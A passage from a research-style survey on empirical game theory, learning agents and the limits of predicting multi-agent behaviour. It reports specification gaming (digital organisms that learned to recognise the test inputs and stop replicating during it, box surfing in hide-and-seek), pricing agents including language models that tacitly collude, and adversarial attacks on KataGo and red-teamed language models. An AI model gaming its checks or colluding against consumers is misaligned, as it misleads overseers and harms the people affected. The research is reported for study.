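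Regret in the full game doesn't always fall with each new solution. In the ten-round example, it stays at 2 through nine cooperative solutions and then drops to 0. Wellman and colleagues give a four-strategy game in which it rises from 3 to 4 to 5 before reaching 0 with the last strategy. An analyst who sees regret stay flat or rise therefore can't conclude that the search has failed.

The size of the regret also matters, because two points out of 30 is a small reward for finding a better strategy. Always defect has no regret, but it may be a worse prediction of how people play, since they tend to defect only near the end.

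### Using machine learning to find the next strategy

A person can work out which strategy to add to the ten-round game, but this is much harder in a complicated market, so researchers began to automate the search. They used genetic algorithms in 2006 and reinforcement learning in 2009. Both methods produced trading strategies that beat earlier hand-written ones.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) combined the method with deep neural networks and called their procedure policy-space response oracles (PSRO). "Policy" is the machine-learning term for a strategy, and an oracle here is a procedure that finds a good reply to given opponents.

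Each player starts with one policy, which chooses moves at random. The procedure estimates a payoff table for the current policies and assigns each one a probability. A new neural network then plays many games against opponents drawn with those probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to make well-rewarded moves more often, until it is an approximate best reply to those opponents. The procedure adds the network to the table and repeats these steps. The opponents' policies stay fixed during training, so the network doesn't have to adapt to changing opponents.

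Each new network learns to beat a mix of earlier policies, weighted by probabilities that the procedure sets. If those probabilities come from an equilibrium of the table, PSRO becomes a version of the double oracle algorithm of 2003. With exact best replies, that algorithm is certain to reach an equilibrium of a finite two-player game, though it may have to add every strategy first. Giving all earlier policies equal probability reproduces fictitious play, a method from 1951. Lanctot and colleagues argued that a network trained only against an equilibrium may do badly against anyone who plays differently, so they gave every earlier policy at least a small probability.

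The main objection to empirical game-theoretic analysis is that its conclusions hold only for the strategies in the table. In the ten-round game, three strategies made full cooperation look stable, and adding a fourth overturned that result. The usual reply is that repeated search looks well beyond the initial list, so it is likely to find the most damaging omissions. Finding a better reply refutes a proposed equilibrium, but failing to find one does not confirm it, because the learning algorithm may have missed one. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that theory gives few strong links between solutions of the restricted game and solutions of the full one, so confidence rests mostly on experiments. Adding strategies also cannot correct a simulator that misrepresents the real market.

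### Sampling error in the table

A small random error in the table's entries can change which equilibria the table has. In an example from Wellman and colleagues, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another, and each bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next good would add to the value of its winnings. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of each combination. If everyone bids 30%, each bidder earns 51.5, and one who switched to 50% would earn 44.2, so this is clearly an equilibrium. If everyone bids 50%, each earns 36.8, and one who switched to 30% would earn 36.9, so an error of about 0.1 could decide whether the table has a second equilibrium.

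Regret is the difference between two payoffs. If every entry is within ε of its true value, the regret can be wrong by at most 2ε, so an exact equilibrium of the table has a true regret of at most 2ε among the included strategies. A standard result gives the number of simulations needed for this accuracy. Let c be the range of possible payoffs, N the number of entries and δ the acceptable chance of failure. Then each combination needs

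m ≥ c² ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

simulations.

Suppose the players in the ten-round game sometimes made random mistakes. Totals can range from 0 to 50, and the four-strategy table has 16 entries. To tell a regret of 2 from a regret of 0, the analyst might want every entry to be within half a point of its true value. The analyst would need about 32,300 matches per combination to be 95% sure of that. Adding more strategies raises this number only slowly, but halving the allowed error ε quadruples it.

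Such guarantees are often very conservative. Wellman and colleagues simulated each combination in a small auction game 20 times, and a related formula guaranteed payoffs only to within about 5.63. They then used bootstrapping, which draws repeatedly from the recorded payoffs, to build 50 new versions of the table. Across these versions, the original solution had an average regret of 0.24, and 95% of the values were at or below 0.72. The true regret was 0.01. Bootstrapping usually gives a more realistic estimate than the guarantee, but it can't account for rare outcomes missing from the recorded data.

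Analysts can also get more information from each simulation. A run of the 2003 supply chain game took seven hours of processor time, and its result depended heavily on random consumer demand. Correcting the payoffs for unusually high or low demand cut the number of runs needed by up to half. In *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022) replaced the ordinary table of final payoffs with a tree that also includes some of the events during the game and their order, such as a chance event that one player saw before moving. Including even a little of this structure greatly reduced the error in the estimated payoffs.

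### Keeping the number of combinations manageable

With n players and s strategies there are sⁿ combinations, so twenty players with three strategies have about 3.5 billion. If the players are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters. The count then falls to

(n + s − 1)! / (n! (s − 1)!),

which is 231 in this case. Symmetry is less helpful when there are many strategies, since twenty players with ten strategies still have about 10 million combinations.

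Player reduction replaces a large game with a smaller one. For example, an analyst might model a market of 216 traders as a six-player game. In deviation-preserving reduction, the player whose payoff the analyst is estimating stands for one trader, and each of the other five stands for 43. With ten strategies, the six-player game has 5,005 strategy combinations. In an earlier method, every player stood for an equal block of traders, so the whole block changed strategy together. Deviation-preserving reduction keeps the effect of one trader changing strategy, which is what regret measures. The method can still be badly wrong in some games, but a 2018 study of financial markets with up to 216 agents found that it added little regret compared with the ordinary variation in results.

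An analyst can check a proposed equilibrium without the full payoff table. If twenty interchangeable players all use the same strategy out of ten available, the analyst needs only the payoffs for that combination and for the nine others in which one player switches. Finding an equilibrium to check is usually harder, and in some games it is hard even with the full table.

### Language models as strategy writers and players

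Language models can take over the search for new strategies. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the PSRO cycle but had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new strategy as a computer program, which people can read and check. They tested the resulting strategies in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs, most of which had patterns that an opponent could exploit. In one version, the researchers gave the model the code of its main opponents and let it revise a program that was losing to them. This version gained an average of 159.8 points a match and lost 37.7 to its toughest opponent. Standard PSRO with neural networks lost an average of 108.9 points a match and 423.2 to its toughest opponent.

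A version with a more powerful evolutionary search lost less to its worst opponent (25.2 points, though the uncertainty ranges overlap) but also gained less on average (50.5 points). Hennes and colleagues explain that weak strategies drop out of the equilibrium, so later programs are trained more to withstand strong opponents than to exploit weak ones. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model revised the PSRO procedure itself so that it would find hard-to-exploit strategies faster.

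Other researchers use language models as the players. In *CoopEval* (2026), each row or column of a payoff table stands for a language model that a player could choose to play for it. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues estimated a similar table for models negotiating how to divide a set of items.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether firms would have reason to choose pricing programs that collude, meaning they keep prices high without an explicit agreement. They measured collusion on a scale from 0% (competitive profits) to 100% (joint monopoly profits). Most of their experiments used Q-learning, in which a program keeps updating its estimate of how much each price will earn. The firms chose from ten combinations of starting policy and learning speed. When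 both firms had the same costs, one equilibrium reached about 70% collusion and another about 50%. When one firm's costs were 20% lower, collusion broke down because that firm did better by competing.

An earlier study found 75.9% collusion between firms with even more unequal costs, but both of its programs used the same learning settings. Luo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they let each firm choose its own strategy. They also show that a tournament score can be misleading. In a comparison of twelve strategies, a fast-learning program that started with optimistic estimates of its future profits had the highest average score by a small margin, but it had substantial regret against the equilibrium mixture because more cautious programs could exploit it.

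In their language-model experiment, each of six strategies consisted of a prompt, with or without a record of earlier play. After 50 rounds, two were pure equilibria. One used a record of play against Tit for Tat and a prompt to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. The other used a prompt with no strategic advice and a record of play against a Q-learning program that colluded but was hard to exploit. The model had high regret when it was given the same Q-learning record but instructed to stay profitable even against a rival's best reply. Changing the prompt can therefore turn an equilibrium strategy into a poor one, and six strategies are a tiny sample of those a firm could create by rewording the prompt.

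## Learning agents that behaved in ways their designers had not foreseen, 1990s to 2020s

Researchers who evolve or train a strategy choose only the setting, the score and the search method. They have often observed emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole system that nobody wrote into any agent or rule.

### Digital evolution

The biologist Tom Ray built an early system of this kind, Tierra, in 1990. It was a simulated computer filled with small programs that copied themselves, with occasional copying errors. The system deleted the oldest programs and those that caused the most errors. Programs had no score to maximise, so they spread only by leaving more copies.

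Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but the first run that did not crash produced parasites. These programs lacked copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, and because they were shorter, they took less processor time to copy. Programs that resisted the parasites then appeared, as did parasites that overcame the resistance. Parasitism was possible because programs found the code they needed by matching short patterns, and Ray's rules let them match patterns in other programs as well as their own.

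*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this story among 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots or simulated creatures. Few such stories had been published before, because researchers usually treated the unexpected behaviour as a bug to fix. The collection is good evidence that surprises occur in many kinds of system, but it can't show how often, because Lehman and colleagues asked specifically for surprising cases.

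Charles Ofria described trying to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations without letting them evolve to replicate faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, as he expected, but then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. Some organisms then only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

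Another story came from a 1997 student tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, in which programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entrant had evolved a neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. It won many games by immediately choosing such a square, because its opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed.

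### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, three to nine boxes and a random layout of walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

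Each game of hide-and-seek lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40%. At each later step, the hiders scored 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers scored the opposite. Agents were not directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps. All the agents used copies of one neural network, which improved through self-play. Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents' strategies went through six stages.

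| Stage | Games played by then | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 3 | About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 4 | About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 5 | About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters |
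| 6 | Later | Hiders lock every box before building a shelter |

According to Quanta Magazine, Baker and colleagues had predicted that the agents would chase, hide and build forts. They thought the fourth stage would be the last, because the hiders seemed to have removed the seekers' only tool. They did not foresee the fifth stage, which they called box surfing. An agent could push itself in any direction even when off the ground, and it could grab a box beneath it. If it did both, the box moved with the agent on top. Seekers climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box and rode it to the shelter. OpenAI said it had not known that its environment supported some of the strategies that appeared.

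Agents found other loopholes too. Some hiders fled the arena while shielding themselves with boxes, and some agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics engine, the software that calculates how objects move.

The researchers followed the six stages by measuring how far agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. They could not have identified the stages from the scores alone. The hiders' average score, for example, kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

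In a variant of hide-and-seek, seekers scored by eating food pellets and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes.

These skills did not transfer well to other tasks. The team tested the trained agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and compared their results with those of networks trained from scratch. On a shelter-building task, the hide-and-seek agents reached the same final score as those networks but learned slightly more slowly.

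### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

Economists studied learning agents because companies were handing pricing decisions to software, and regulators wondered whether the programs might learn to collude without being told to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) using Q-learning, the method that Luo and colleagues later used in their payoff table.

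In the main experiment, two programs represented competing firms, and each chose one of 15 prices in every period. Each program remembered both prices from the previous period, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, or 3,375 estimates in all. After each period, it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

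new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate, α, was 0.15, and the weight on future profit, δ, was 0.95. The programs sometimes chose prices at random, with a probability that fell from 67% after 100,000 periods to about 2% after a million. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each ending when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

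The programs averaged 85% on the collusion scale that Luo and colleagues also used, where 100% means joint monopoly profits. The average ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of random exploration. The average was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

Theory already allowed for high prices, which can be an equilibrium when firms care enough about the future. But no theorem guaranteed that Q-learning programs would settle on stable strategies when they played each other, let alone on collusive ones. In a 2008 study of firms that chose how much to produce, Waltman and Kaymak found output below the competitive level even when the programs had no memory and so could not punish a rival. This suggested that the programs had failed to learn the best strategy.

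Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for signs of punishment. When they removed the programs' memory or made them care much less about the future, most of the extra profit disappeared. They also forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the profits of the firm that made it. Grim Trigger never appeared, because a single random price cut during training would have started a very long price war.

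Critics object that this learning is too slow to matter in practice. In one typical setup, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem, but noted that profits began to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs before using them. They tested the second point by pairing trained programs with new partners. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

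*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) still considers Q-learning too slow to learn in live markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports no evidence that Q-learning is widely used for pricing, and cites work in which programs that explored enough did not collude.

The high prices are well established, but economists also disagree about why they last. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices and the apparent punishment, then tested the strategies with learning switched off. They concluded that collusion lasts because the programs never try undercutting each other, even though doing so would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can become locked into high prices without any punishment. Calvano and colleagues' calculations suggest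 otherwise, since both programs were at an equilibrium in about half of their sessions, and on average a program could have gained only about 0.2% by switching to its best reply.

Language models weaken the objection about slow training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Q-learning programs often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them, whereas language models can work from written instructions in many different settings. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine language models set prices in markets with two and three firms. The models differed in how much they colluded, but at least one kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models running simulated firms divided up product markets without communicating with each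 other.

Real markets may be less favourable to collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use nearly identical agents in very simple markets, while real firms use different models, prompts and information. Luo and colleagues' finding that a cost difference broke up collusion gives this objection some support. However, *Learning to Charge More* cites 2024 evidence that pricing software raised petrol stations' margins only in markets with more than one station, as one would expect if the software weakened competition.

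### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself. There was reason to expect this training to leave it with few weaknesses, since idealised forms of self-play lead to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, and any easy trick should turn up during training.

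Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could predict KataGo's replies by querying its neural network, but in the game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

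Researchers trained an adversary against a version of the Go program KataGo that had been patched to resist an earlier adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even when the unpatched KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

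The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, but human amateurs can beat the adversary, so the results are intransitive. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so even millions of games of self-play cover only a minute fraction of them and can leave whole regions of play almost untested. The network has to generalise to the rest. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned to use local clues to judge whether a group of stones was safe, and that these clues fail for large rings. If neither copy of KataGo tends to attack such rings in self-play, few games will expose the mistake.

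From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this fix and two others against newly trained adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

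| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, network from December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, network from May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, trained from scratch | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. The other three used variations of the ring attack. The defences helped, and one adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defence at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. But it was much easier to defend against a known attack than a new one.

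Because a different type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They did not train a Go program in another way to test this directly. They suggest trying methods such as PSRO, which trains each new agent against a mixture of earlier ones.

### Which surprises could designers have predicted?

Some surprises happen because the score does not match what the designer wants. In one case collected by Lehman and colleagues, the researcher Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose, and got creatures shaped like poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

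Designers can predict many such results by asking what the easiest way to get a high score is. In the hide-and-seek variant with food, a designer who asked this might have foreseen that the hiders would trap the seekers, who could not move during the preparation phase. Krcah's second attempt shows that a designer can easily get the answer wrong even when they know about the problem. Lehman and colleagues also warn that hindsight bias makes a result seem more predictable once people know it.

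Loopholes in the harness are harder to predict, because the designer may not know they exist. A program evolved to play the video game Q*bert found a sequence of moves that made the game keep awarding points without advancing to the next level. This raised the record for such programs from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The game's original developers had not known about the bug, although people had played the game for decades. Designers can test for particular loopholes. The hide-and-seek team, for example, could have checked whether an agent could move a box while standing on it. But designers cannot test every combination of actions, so they need to watch games as well as read the scores.

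Researchers can often predict by careful thought how an opponent will respond to a new strategy, but not where a long series of responses will lead. In hide-and-seek, seemingly minor features of the arena changed the outcome. The agents reached all six stages in the standard game, only four when the researchers removed the walls, and only two when each team also had just one agent. In pricing games, researchers can use theory to identify possible equilibria but often cannot predict which one the learning programs will reach. Chaos and computational irreducibility, which can make a system unpredictable even to someone who knows all its rules, limit such predictions further.

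Wang and colleagues knew in advance that KataGo must have weaknesses, because perfect play in Go is out of reach. They could not tell from its design where those weaknesses were, so they found them by training an opponent to look for them. Researchers have since used this approach elsewhere. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in poker and other games against an adversary that removed some of their available moves. In a group of related poker games, the adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in the smallest game and 4.8 times as much in the largest.

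*GPT-Red* (2026) trained attacking and defending language models against each other, and the defenders became more robust than those trained against fixed attackers. Training each attacker against several defenders also produced a wider variety of attacks. Finding no weakness does not prove that there is none, and the same limit applies to the search for better strategies in an empirical game.

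## Limits on predicting how a system of players will behave

An observer who knows the rules of a game and the exact program of every player may still be unable to predict what will happen, for four reasons. Some outcomes can be learned only by running the system. Players who learn from each other can behave chaotically. An equilibrium, the usual forecast in game theory, can take too long to find. Finally, in some games no smooth adjustment rule reliably leads players to equilibrium.

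### Outcomes that only a run reveals

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Bedau (1997) calls a property of a whole system weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived from them only by simulation. This definition doesn't depend on anyone being surprised, whereas *Varieties of Emergence* counts a phenomenon as weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the rules.

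The two definitions can classify the same behaviour differently. Box surfing in hide-and-seek surprised OpenAI's researchers, so it was emergent in the second sense, but nobody has shown that only a simulation could reveal it, as the first sense requires.

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain objects that Bedau's condition is too easy to meet. A system might produce a patternless string of moves that nobody can derive without running the system, and it would be odd to call that emergent. Berenstain also requires the large-scale behaviour to be compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing everything that happened.

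A shortcut for predicting a system's state is easiest to see in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by one fixed rule. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* also uses these systems as examples. Suppose a row of cells is white except for one black cell, and a cell is black at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is black now. After 2 steps, the only black cells are 2 places to either side of the start. After 4 steps they are 4 places away, and the same holds for every power of two. Anyone can therefore give the state after 1,024 steps without working through the 1,023 before it.

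Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that the behaviour of many systems cannot be predicted in fewer steps than the systems themselves take, a property he called computational irreducibility. If a system can carry out any computation that a computer can, no general method can predict its behaviour in fewer steps.

*No-regret Learning In Games Is Turing Complete* proves that learning algorithms in games can carry out any computation. No general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so there is also no general method that can decide, for every game and starting point, whether the players will reach an equilibrium.

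This limit applies to methods that must work for every game, and many particular games are easy to work out. Irreducibility concerns the exact course of events, but an average may still have a simple formula. Two Tit for Tat players who occasionally make mistakes average 2.25 points a round, although nobody can say in advance which rounds will go wrong. Even an irreducible system can be forecast if the simulation runs faster than the real system. For example, pricing programs that would need years to settle in a live market can settle far sooner on a computer.

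### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

A simulation can give the wrong answer if its starting values are slightly off and the system magnifies the error. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that this can happen when two players learn rock-paper-scissors.

A win scored 1 and a loss −1. A tie scored ε for one player and −ε for the other, so one player's gain was always the other's loss. Each player had a probability for each move and kept adjusting it:

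rate of change of a move's probability = its probability × (its expected payoff − the player's average payoff).

Moves that did better than average became more likely, at a speed that depended on how much better they did. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, but the players never settled there. When ties scored zero, the probabilities of the moves followed regular, repeating patterns. When ε was 0.25 or 0.5, some starting points led to regular patterns and others to chaos. The two kinds of starting point were so finely mixed that Sato and colleagues considered it impossible to predict which behaviour would follow from an arbitrary one.

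They identified chaos by calculating the Lyapunov exponent, λ, which measures how fast two nearly identical starting points move apart. If the initial gap is δ (here an error, not the chance of another round), then after a time t it has grown to about

δ × e^(λt).

A forecast stops being useful when this gap reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

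t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The initial error δ appears only inside a logarithm, so better measurement extends the prediction horizon surprisingly little. Making δ a thousand times smaller adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon, however accurate the original measurement was.

The next table shows the formula's results for the exponents that Sato and colleagues found at ε = 0.5. The first player starts by choosing rock half the time and paper with the probability shown. The forecast fails when its error reaches 0.1. If one move scores 1 point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one unit of time.

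| Starting probability of paper | λ | Horizon with an initial error of 0.001 | Horizon with an initial error of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0616 | 75 | 187 |
| 2% | 0.0350 | 132 | 329 |
| 3% | 0.0281 | 164 | 410 |
| 4% | 0.0121 | 381 | 951 |
| 5% | about 0 | no such limit | no such limit |

These horizons are approximate, because λ is a long-run average and errors grow faster at some moments than others. Changing one starting probability from 4% to 5% is enough to turn chaotic learning into regular learning.

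Sato and colleagues also gave a reason to expect chaos among capable players. If one player's learning follows a regular pattern, an opponent who can extrapolate even crudely will spot and exploit it. They conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners will therefore end up either at equilibrium or in chaos, since neither gives the opponent anything to exploit. This remains a conjecture, and the players they studied could not extrapolate.

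### How common chaos is

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games with 50 moves per player and random payoffs. Each player kept a score for every move:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

The player then chose each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × the move's score). The parameter α sets how fast the player forgets, and β sets how strongly it favours high-scoring moves.

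Players usually settled on fixed strategies if they forgot quickly and one player's gain was close to the other's loss. If they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, their play usually became cyclic or chaotic. In one chaotic run, the probability of a move fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between bursts in which the player used it often. The chaos often involved many independent directions of movement. This makes play very hard to predict from past data, because an observer would need an enormous record to find earlier situations like the present one. Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are unlearnable by any method.

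Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that chaos became more common as the number of players grew. They calculated that the range of conditions in which learning always reaches a single stable outcome shrinks towards zero with more players. They could check this by simulation only in small games, because a game with ten players and ten possible moves per player needs 100 billion random payoffs.

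Both studies used random payoffs, whereas payoffs in real games usually have some structure. In a pricing game, for instance, neighbouring prices earn similar profits. The two-firm pricing programs described earlier settled on stable strategies, though they used a different learning rule. Galla and Farmer compared their rule with experiments on people and found that human memory and responsiveness could fall in or near the chaotic range. They cautioned that those experiments used games with only a few moves. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even with two moves per player, but acknowledged doubts about whether its learning rule represents how people learn.

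The same results also make it easier to predict whether learning will settle. An analyst can often tell from how strongly the players' interests conflict and how long their memories are, even without being able to forecast the moves. Sanders and colleagues compare this to fluid flow, where engineers can predict turbulence from a few measurements but not where each eddy will form.

### Averages that stay predictable

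In the rock-paper-scissors game, every path gave each player the same long-run average payoff as the equilibrium. At equilibrium, wins and losses cancel and a third of rounds are ties, so with ε = 0.5 one player gains an average of 1/6 of a point per round and the other loses the same amount. A forecaster could predict this average correctly without being able to predict who would win the next round.

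Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved a similar result for a large population choosing between two options that become more costly as more people use them, such as two roads. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road, and let b be the share at which both roads are equally slow, which is the equilibrium. In the simplest case, all drivers learn in the same way. After each round, the odds against choosing the first road change according to

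ln((1 − x′)/x′) = ln((1 − x)/x) + a(x − b),

where x′ is the next round's share and a is the speed of learning. Adding this up over T rounds shows that the total change in the logarithm equals a times the sum of all the gaps x − b. The logarithm can't grow without limit, because crowding on either road pushes drivers back to the other. The average gap must therefore shrink towards zero as T grows, even if the share itself never settles.

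Bielawski and colleagues showed that the population's average also reaches its equilibrium value when drivers learn at different speeds, although a single driver's average may not. When the two roads had different costs, fast enough learning always led to chaos.

Other averages can stay away from equilibrium. If the costs of the two roads are (1 − b)x and b(1 − x), the average cost per driver is

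b(1 − b) + (x − b)².

The second term is zero at equilibrium and positive at any other share. Suppose b is one half and the share alternates between 20% and 80%, as it can when a is about 9.2. The average share equals the equilibrium share, but the average cost is 0.34 instead of 0.25. A planner who assumed equilibrium would correctly predict the average traffic on each road but underestimate the average delay by more than a quarter.

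A more general guarantee covers no-regret learning, in which a player's average regret over all past play falls to zero. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues describe the standard result that the frequencies of play then approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by committing to a single move in advance. The set can contain many such patterns, so the guarantee may narrow a forecast only slightly.

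### Why equilibria are hard to find

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, usually called a Nash equilibrium, if players may randomise. His proof doesn't give a quick way to find one.

A simple method for a two-player game is to guess which moves each player uses, then solve linear equations to find the probability of each move. There are 7 × 7 = 49 guesses to check if each player has three possible moves, and about 10³⁰ if each has 50. Better methods exist, but Sanders and colleagues point out that even for the best known ones, the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the game.

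Computer scientists have shown that this difficulty is probably unavoidable. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes PPAD as the class of search problems that always have a solution and can be efficiently converted into the problem of finding an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, so an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in the class. Most experts think that no efficient method exists, but nobody has proved it.

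Players' learning is itself a computation. If players always reached an equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps, and each step was easy to compute, simulating them would be an efficient way to find equilibria. So if PPAD is hard, there must be games in which players whose steps are easy to compute do not reach equilibrium quickly. This undermines a common defence of using equilibrium to predict behaviour, that players will reach it eventually.

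PPAD-completeness does not show that an equilibrium is hard to find in any particular game. Efficient methods exist for two-player zero-sum games, and anyone can find the equilibrium of a single-round prisoner's dilemma from its payoff table. PPAD-completeness also does not show that the players' behaviour is hard to predict, because an observer can simulate them for a thousand rounds without finding an equilibrium if each step is easy to compute.

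PPAD-completeness concerns how difficult a game is relative to the size of its payoff table. Chess is difficult for another reason. Galla and Farmer put the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷, so nobody could write down its payoff table.

A game can have several equilibria, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma does, so finding one may not be enough to predict how the players will behave. Deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is also computationally hard in general.

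### The impossibility theorem of 2023

Hardness limits how quickly players can reach equilibrium, so they might still reach it given unlimited time. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that, in one sense, even unlimited time is not enough. They considered every rule that determines players' next strategies from their current ones without randomness or sudden jumps in response to small changes, and that keeps players at an equilibrium if they are already there.

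The proof uses a game with three moves for each player. The row player's payoff comes first, and the cells in bold are equilibria.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| Row 3 | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

The game has many ties. For example, rows 1 and 3 both give the row player a payoff of 1 against column 1. Because of these ties, the players can move from one bold cell to the next by gradually changing one player's probabilities, and every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium. The equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

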